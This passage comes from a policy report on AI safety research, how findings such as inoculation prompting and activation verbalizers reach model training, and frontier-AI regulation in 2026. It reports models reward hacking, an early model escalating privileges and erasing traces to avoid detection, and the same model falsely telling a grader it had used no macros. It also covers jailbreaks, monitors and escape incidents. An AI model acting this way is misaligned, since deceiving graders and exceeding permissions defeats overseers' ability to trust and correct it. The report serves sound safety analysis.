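The results vary widely by subfield. All 43 contributions on theory fell into the lowest category, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. Most contributions on evaluations (62.5%) fell into the middle category. Research on control and monitoring needed frontier models most often, at 8.9%. This makes sense, because it is difficult to test whether a safeguard works using a model too weak to get past it.

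These figures are good evidence against the broad claim that safety research needs the frontier, but they have weaknesses. The study's author checked only ten classifications by hand and agreed with five. All the disagreements were by one level and none involved the top category, so the classifier's accuracy there is unknown. When the author reworded the instructions to make the top category easier to reach, 5% of a sample of 100 landed in it, compared with none under the standard instructions. The 2.7% figure could therefore change a lot, but frontier dependence would still be rare.

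Selection is a larger problem. The study could not include unpublished work inside AI companies, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to happen. Outside researchers without access to those models choose problems they can study on weaker ones, so the low figure may partly reflect their limited access. Publications and citations also do not show which research made any model safer. A method that a company used in training but never published could matter more than many well-cited papers.

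A model can also be behind the frontier and still be recent. DeepSeek-R1 came out in 2025, and nobody had anything comparable three years earlier. The share of contributions in the lowest category fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, probably because capable chat models had become available to study. It has barely changed since then, even though the frontier has moved a long way. Many researchers therefore had to wait for models to reach a certain level of ability, but after that they could work with ones well short of the best.

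Researchers can study some safety questions years before AI systems become dangerous, but others only shortly before. They have formally defined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted, and their central results used no AI model. But they need a capable model to study whether a monitor can catch such a model when it is trying to hide something.

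### Should people leave the research to AI?

Doing safety research by hand now may be wasteful if AI could soon do it faster. In 2014, Ord gave later researchers' better tools as one reason to delay, and the argument is much stronger now that AI does some of the work at AI companies. Forethought points out that AI systems would be far easier to hire as researchers than people would, because once one AI can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for.

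AI companies' plans already depend to some extent on useful safety research being done early. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviews Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led OpenAI's alignment work and recently joined its board. Christiano expects that fixing known faults and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest during an intelligence explosion, when AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. Christiano thinks companies should pause before then. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if they proceed as fast as they can.

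One objection is that people would have to trust the AI doing the research. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview recorded in July 2026, gives the example of a future GPT-8 that secretly schemes while designing GPT-9. GPT-8 could pass its own goals to GPT-9, and one bad model could then corrupt every later one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say they believe companies are not on track to align an AI capable of taking over their research. They argue that using a misaligned AI to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position.

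AI may also help more with programming and making models more capable than with alignment, as Ord expects. Models have improved fastest at tasks like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward success. Nobody has a comparable way to check arguments about the safety of a superintelligence. If safety research becomes five times faster while other AI research becomes ten times faster, people will reach each level of capability with less safety work done than if AI had not helped.

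Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it is possible to build advanced AI safely. Lifland (2026), responding to him in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with help from AI. Lifland calls the role of that help in companies' plans "nebulous".

These objections are reasons not to leave everything to AI, but they do not show that people should do all the research. Cotton-Barratt's assumption about diminishing returns can help people decide how to divide the work. Suppose people will do 1,000 units of safety research and AI could add 10,000 more, which would be useful only if people could trust them. If each doubling of trustworthy research helps equally, AI's contribution is worth about three and a half doublings. Raising the chance that its work is trustworthy by one percentage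 point is then worth at least as much as 24 ordinary units of research. These numbers are invented, but whenever AI could do most of the research, people have a strong reason to work first on making that research trustworthy.

Jurkovic (2026) reaches a similar view through a different argument in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommending that some researchers focus on aligning and controlling the earliest automated researchers. Some of this work depends on design choices that companies are already making. Current models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people and monitoring programs check it. Training that makes the reasoning unreadable might make models more efficient, but Ord thinks such research could be among the most harmful anyone has ever done. A company that gave up readable reasoning now would make its future AI researchers harder to supervise.

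### How much time do forecasters think is left?

Forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

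Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these updates but worries that some people are overreacting. Patel (2026) reports a discussion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* between Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who has long expected slower progress. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody should rely on a narrow range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much.

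| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, to Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028 |
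| Mowshowitz | AI able to take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, to Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years |

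The forecasts in the table are for different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. For example, an AI could replace a company's researchers some time before it could overthrow a government. Several of the forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Ord's forecast is older than the METR estimate and might be different now.

Such forecasts have a poor record. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on world events, were among the furthest off, while heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred. This is a reason to take the early dates seriously, though forecasts can move in either direction. Kokotajlo's median for AI able to do nearly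 all remote jobs was once 2027, then moved later. After that, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved a related forecast, for AI that replaces software engineers, earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

Even Erdil's 20% is more than twice the 9% at which research aimed at the early danger became worthwhile in the worked example. A sceptic about fast progress can therefore have good reason to support research that would produce useful results within two years. The forecasts differ more in their implications for longer projects. If research will take until the end of 2028 and is useless once AI surpasses human experts, it keeps about 80% of its expected value on Erdil's forecast but less than half on Kokotajlo's.

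Jurkovic advises people to choose work that can produce useful results within six to twelve months. For technical researchers outside AI companies, that means measuring how far AI has automated AI research and investigating incidents inside those companies. A doctorate or a new research field would take much longer.

Ord thinks the people who worry most about AI are already neglecting slow projects. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI in that time, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If it was several times better than the author's next best project, it is still the right choice. Ord wants the field as a whole, rather than each person, to prepare for the full range of dates, with some people working on what would help next year and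 others on what would help in the 2030s.

Mowshowitz judges plans for the whole world more strictly than Ord judges careers. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows or has no fallback in case progress is slower. Most of the research in this report would take too long by that standard if it started today. Even a finding that arrives within a year is useful only if a developer has time to adopt it before training the model it is meant for.

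## How does a research finding get into a model before release?

Only the people who train a model can change how they train it. Researchers elsewhere have to convince them to use a finding, and any change has to fit a schedule that in 2026 often allowed only weeks between models. A finding can reach them through the company's own staff, a published description of a fault or method, or new hires. Successful findings have usually reached them in more than one of these ways.

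### How findings reach the people who train models

A finding gets into a model most directly when the researchers work for the developer. Anthropic first assessed a model family's alignment during training with the Claude 4 models. Besides blackmail in invented dilemmas, it found that the models had become easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards and more willing to follow harmful system prompts. The company concluded that it had to improve its safety training, and it could start without persuading anyone outside the company.

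Employees of AI companies cannot always share what they find. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications, and says this affected which projects people were willing to take on. A finding made inside one company may therefore improve only that company's models.

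Outsiders can publish a fault that developers cannot ignore, preferably one that a company can reproduce in its own models within days. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, an essay on how outside work reaches AI companies, attributes much of Owain Evans's influence to such work. Evans, of the research group Truthful AI, looks for results that he can state in a sentence or two with few caveats.

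When researchers publish a flaw in a model, the developer still has to find a fix. Outside researchers can supply one themselves, and the developer is most likely to adopt it if engineers can add it to their existing training process.

Researchers also take their methods with them when they change jobs. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, trains many of the people AI companies and safety organisations later hire. Applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

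### From insecure code to inoculation prompting

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task "emergent misalignment". Betley and his co-author Evans worked outside OpenAI, the company that made the model.

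OpenAI researchers followed up on the finding within months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

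To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into "features" that people can often interpret. They compared the features before and after the bad training and narrowed 2.1 million down to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later linked similar features in other models to web pages about villains and domination. On this account, the model learns in pretraining how a villain behaves, and the narrow bad examples push it towards that role.

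In the original study, Betley and colleagues also found that the model did not become broadly misaligned in their tests when the users in the training examples said they wanted insecure code for teaching. This suggested a remedy, and in October 2025 two teams published papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, on a method that works in a similar way.

Training examples can teach a model an unwanted behaviour along with a useful one. To prevent this, a developer can add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, keep the answers the same, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" added to the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English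 once the instruction was removed. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In three settings, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) mainly studied reward hacking. They trained a small model entirely on code that passed the one visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems properly than it had before training. The method can be sensitive to wording, though. In a sycophancy test, an instruction to treat the user's answer as correct became much less effective when they changed its first word from "Behave" to "Respond".

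This finding seems to have changed how a company trains its models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning, citing a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. This evidence is second-hand and does not show how much any released model improved. Researchers outside Anthropic discovered the fault, but the remedy came partly from within the company, since the team led by Wichers included Anthropic employees and members of its fellowship programme. That team started from the problem of imperfect grading, so emergent misalignment was not the method's only origin.

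Evidence on how well the method works is mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to reward hack with an inoculation prompt scored about the same for misalignment as models that never learned to hack. The same study tried to get this effect by training a model on invented documents, which convinced it that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief even in debate, but the belief did not stop the misalignment from spreading.

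Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can make misalignment harder to see without removing it. Prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the researchers trained a model on its own answers or included written reasoning, as Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably does.

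Other simple remedies had the same weakness. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code. Wang and colleagues had found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment, but Dubiński and colleagues could still bring it out with code-related prompts after training on 10,000. A developer that ran only the standard tests would miss the remaining misalignment.

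Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve. They recommend closer checks on training environments and transcripts, with inoculation prompting for the cases those checks miss.

### From activation oracles to the examination of Claude Mythos

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which hold information that may never appear in its answer. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about these numbers in ordinary language. An investigator runs the suspect model on a prompt, copies its activations into the prompt of a second model (the oracle), and asks the oracle, for example, what the first model is hiding.

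The oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers. In each, it must identify what instructions a model was following, whether a statement was true, or which words came before or after a passage. Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals. Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, or $30 and $270 at $3 per GPU-hour.

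The paper appeared in December 2025. Anthropic used a version of the paper's method to examine Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, and again to examine Claude Mythos Preview, whose card came out on 7 April. *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game* treats this as proof that outside research can reach the most advanced models within weeks.

The work was less independent than that suggests. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at Anthropic, one of the models they tested was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic presented the work on its research blog. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the company's tool only as "related to" activation oracles. Anthropic had renamed it an "activation verbalizer" because it trained the tool differently. The same four researchers helped write the paper on that training method,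 *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The two projects probably developed side by side, rather than one simply leading to the other. The later paper's other authors include Dan Mossing, the contact for OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment, so expertise had also moved between companies.

A verbalizer does not need examples with known answers. One copy of the model turns an activation, h, into a written description. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its best guess at the original activation, ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards descriptions that lead to a good guess, which means a small squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as:

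share of variation explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their verbalizers reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the verbalizer to examine some disturbing behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview. In one internal coding session, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, but the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". In a training task that prohibited macros, the model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader.

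These discoveries mainly changed what Anthropic knew about the model. The company did not see such cover-ups in the final version, but that does not mean the verbalizer was responsible for the improvement. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. It did sometimes fix training problems exposed by another tool, a set of detectors built with a sparse autoencoder. It never used the detectors' readings directly as a training signal. Doing so might teach a model to evade the detectors while still misbehaving.

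The case of Opus 4.6 links the verbalizer more closely to training. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the training data and found examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language. A developer can fix such data before release.

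The tools make mistakes. Verbalizers invent details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that automated auditors with a verbalizer found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors with other tools found it in less than 3%. Later in 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

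### The safety tax

A safety measure's "safety tax" is the expense, delay or loss of performance it causes for a developer. The table includes two measures from earlier in the report for comparison.

| Measure | Main cost | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | An extra instruction in training prompts, usually with little loss of ability | Anthropic, in reinforcement learning |
| Activation oracle | 10 to 90 GPU-hours of training in the published experiments | Anthropic has a related tool |
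| Activation verbalizer | Reinforcement learning on two copies of the model, then hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads | Anthropic, in audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Wider monitoring of reinforcement learning | About 20% as much computing as the work it monitors | OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Filtering dangerous knowledge from pretraining data | Under 1% of training computation in one study, but a new pretraining run if the filter misses something | Some developers, with few details published |

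Inexpensive, quick methods tend to spread first because a small team can try one without asking for a larger budget or a later release date, and can drop it if it fails. Inoculation prompting requires no new data, no change to the training objective and no work on the model's internals. Wichers and colleagues also applied it to data with no bad behaviour, to check for harm, and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. Improving the grading would solve reward hacking more thoroughly, but they point out that this can be very difficult or expensive.

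Compute requirements also affect how much a company uses a method it already has. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly ran detectors that need less compute on samples of training transcripts, but it considers the verbalizer impractical for monitoring at that scale. This is a partial counterexample to the idea that developers adopt whatever works, since Anthropic invented the verbalizer and has good evidence that it is useful, but doesn't use it on most of the training process.

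Well-supported proposals that developers have rejected outright are harder to find. The inexpensive, tamper-resistant biology filter built by O'Brien and colleagues might be one, but developers publish few details of their filtering, so a company may have adopted something similar without announcing it. Developers also seldom publish the ideas they turned down, so the known cases are mostly successes and probably make getting a finding into a model look easier than it is.

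A partial remedy can be too attractive if it is easy to adopt. Inoculation prompting lets a company keep using training tasks that reward cheating, and its usual tests may not reveal the problems that remain. OpenAI accepted the much greater burden of wider monitoring only after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

A coding model that cheats on its tests is both a safety problem and a bad product, so stopping the cheating also makes the model more useful. The model that Wichers and colleagues inoculated, for example, solved more problems. Some critics conclude that safety research helps companies release powerful systems sooner, and that the public would be safer if obvious faults kept those systems off the market.

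Safety research can raise or lower the risk to the public, depending on what the company would have done without it. In an invented example, a company will release a model only if it thinks the chance of serious harm is below 5%. It currently estimates 8%, while the true figure is 20%. New research removes the most visible faults, which reduces the company's estimate to 4% but the true figure only to 15%. The company now releases a model it would have held back, and the public faces a 15% risk from that release instead of none. If the company would have released the model anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 20% to 15%.

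The second case seems more realistic for most models so far, because known faults have rarely kept a model off the market for long. The critics' argument is stronger for more dangerous models, which companies do sometimes withhold. It is particularly strong against remedies that only make a model look safe, as some of those tested by Dubiński and colleagues did.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all safety research. Discovering emergent misalignment, or detecting a cover-up from a model's activations, makes the company's estimate of the risk more accurate and gives it a reason to delay release. It also matters who would otherwise have done the work. Companies have a commercial motive to stop their models from cheating on coding tasks, so an outsider who does it for them may do little more than speed up the work. They have less motive to pay for theory that would help every developer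 equally and may not be useful for years.

### What if only careful developers adopt it?

As long as safety measures are voluntary, only careful companies will pay for them. Their careless competitors could then move faster, attract more investment and take the lead. On this argument, good safety research without regulation could leave the most capable models with the companies least inclined to use that research.

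The argument depends on how much a safety measure burdens the company that adopts it. No company will lose its lead by adding a sentence to its training prompts, and even a careless company wants code that works. The worry is more serious for measures that use a lot of computing power and bring in no customers, such as extensive monitoring of models in training.

Technical research and campaigning for rules that bind everyone depend on each other, though some people who make this argument would move money from the research to the campaigning. A government can't sensibly require companies to monitor training until somebody has shown how to do it and what it costs. Companies will also resist a rule less if researchers have already made it cheap to follow.

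### Can outsiders do this work without access?

Training a frontier model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to Transformer, and companies keep their best models to themselves. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the most advanced models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

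Neither discovery above required that much. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o as a service, so Betley and colleagues could retrain the model without its weights. Karvonen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on open-weight models. This fits the 2026 study of safety publications, in which only 2.7% of central results needed a frontier model.

Outsiders need access most at the end of the process, when somebody has to test a method in a real training run. In both cases, Anthropic employees were already among the researchers by then. Outsiders also need access to check the results, because nobody outside Anthropic can retrain a Claude model without inoculation prompting to see what difference it made.

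Working with a company solves much of this but makes researchers somewhat less independent. Transformer describes a small community in which researchers, funders and company staff are often friends or former colleagues. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says one branch of interpretability is popular partly because Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers associated with them favor it.

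Researchers who hope a company will adopt their method or hire them have a reason to choose problems the company already cares about and to be tactful about its faults. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its dangers. Independent researchers do not have to meet the higher bar, so they are better placed to publish a fault that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

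## What can governments require before release?

Developers tend to adopt cheap safety measures first and leave the expensive ones until something goes wrong. A government can require all companies to adopt the expensive ones at the same time. Its mildest option is to make developers publish their safety plans. Stronger options are to make them notify a regulator, hand over the model for testing, or show that the model's risks are acceptable. The strongest is to give an official the power to block release.

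A rule that applies just before release can still affect much earlier decisions if developers know the standard in advance. They can then plan for the required tests when they choose the training data. The table gives rough judgements of how early in development each requirement could affect decisions.

| Requirement | When it applies | What it could change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety plans and test results | By the time of release | Little directly, though a company may run a test it would be embarrassed to lack |
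| Notify a regulator | Possibly during training | Nothing by itself, but officials gain time to ask questions |
| Give access for testing | Usually weeks before release | Refusals, monitors and the choice of early customers |
| Show that risks are acceptable | From design onwards, if the standard is clear | Data, training and safeguards |
| Face a possible ban on release | When the model is finished | Anything the developer expects the regulator to insist on |

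### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative committee's review, points out that the bill sets no particular standards. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

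Under California law, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the state's attorney general can now enforce them. However, this gives companies a new reason to keep their promises vague.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the prohibition with disclosure duties close to California's, plus a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft federal law follows the same pattern as the New York and California laws and an Illinois bill, with penalties of up to $1 million a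 day.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Such reports may influence how companies train later models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay about a federal bill with similar duties, considers a company that must report every time a model escapes from its test environment. Repairing the environment is no longer enough, so the company has a motive to train models that don't try to escape. But the training might instead teach a model to try only when nobody is watching, and outsiders would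 see fewer reports either way.

### What the European Union requires

LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the EU AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework specifically for AI. The Act was adopted in 2024, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the EU threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so notice may be due before the training run ends.

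Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and to publish a summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

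The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, while Meta refused.

A company that signs the code's chapter on safety and security must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It runs lighter evaluations at points it chooses during development and completes a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market. In most cases, independent evaluators must take part. The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model.

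This rule comes closer than any other described here that is already law to requiring developers to show that a model's risk is acceptable, and it has the best chance of affecting the model's design. A developer that must assess its model during development can change the post-training, or even the data, before it has a finished product to defend. However, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and needs no approval before selling the model. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which would work for a hosted model but could not retrieve downloaded weights.

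### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its main scheme for testing models before release comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold to become "covered frontier models".

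The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners rather than to the public, so officials may see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

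Access at this stage is too late to change what a model learned in pretraining. It could lead a developer to strengthen refusals, add monitors or keep some abilities from most customers, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The order also covers only one kind of danger. An earlier order had emphasised AI safety in the sense of aligning models with human values. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift away from that and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models before and after release.

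An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. According to Politico reporting summarised in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May but abruptly rejected it after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. An Associated Press story in Newsday attributes the delay to Trump's concern that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. Politico described three factions in the administration. Sacks favoured innovation, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn the models into weapons. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models, which is roughly what the final order provides. LaCasse found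 the final order almost identical to the draft apart from the shorter period.

At the pace of 2026, it makes a large difference whether the government has 90 days to review a model or 30. Suppose that five companies each finish a covered model every six weeks and the government uses all the time it has. With 30 days per model, it would have between three and four models under review at once. With 90 days it would have nearly eleven, and each company would submit its next model before the government had finished reviewing the previous one.

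The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

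### How voluntary was it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

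Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other models already had the same ability, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official said the controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

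The controls stopped models that were already on sale, but they also affected what other companies did before release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It released the model broadly only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), based on CNBC's reporting, describes officials deciding which organisations would get early access to new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

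The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that one president can do this in secret, without a law from Congress, and could favour political allies or companies in which his family has invested. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar verdict from another part of the political spectrum. It argues that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a powerful model approved.

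The president may lack the power to openly require vetting before release. Just Security argues that the order could not have created a permit system without an existing law or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, also discussed the lack of clear legal authority for mandatory vetting in an interview with Lawfare. However, the government already has the power to impose export controls, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product may comply before finding out whether a court would side with it.

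The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A day earlier, the Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Secrecy about the details of hacking tests is defensible, since an attacker could learn from them, but secrecy about what happens to a model that crosses the threshold is much harder to defend. It wastes the main advantage of acting before release, because a developer that doesn't know the conditions can meet them only by negotiating at the end, when the easiest options are filters and a shorter list of customers.

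### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

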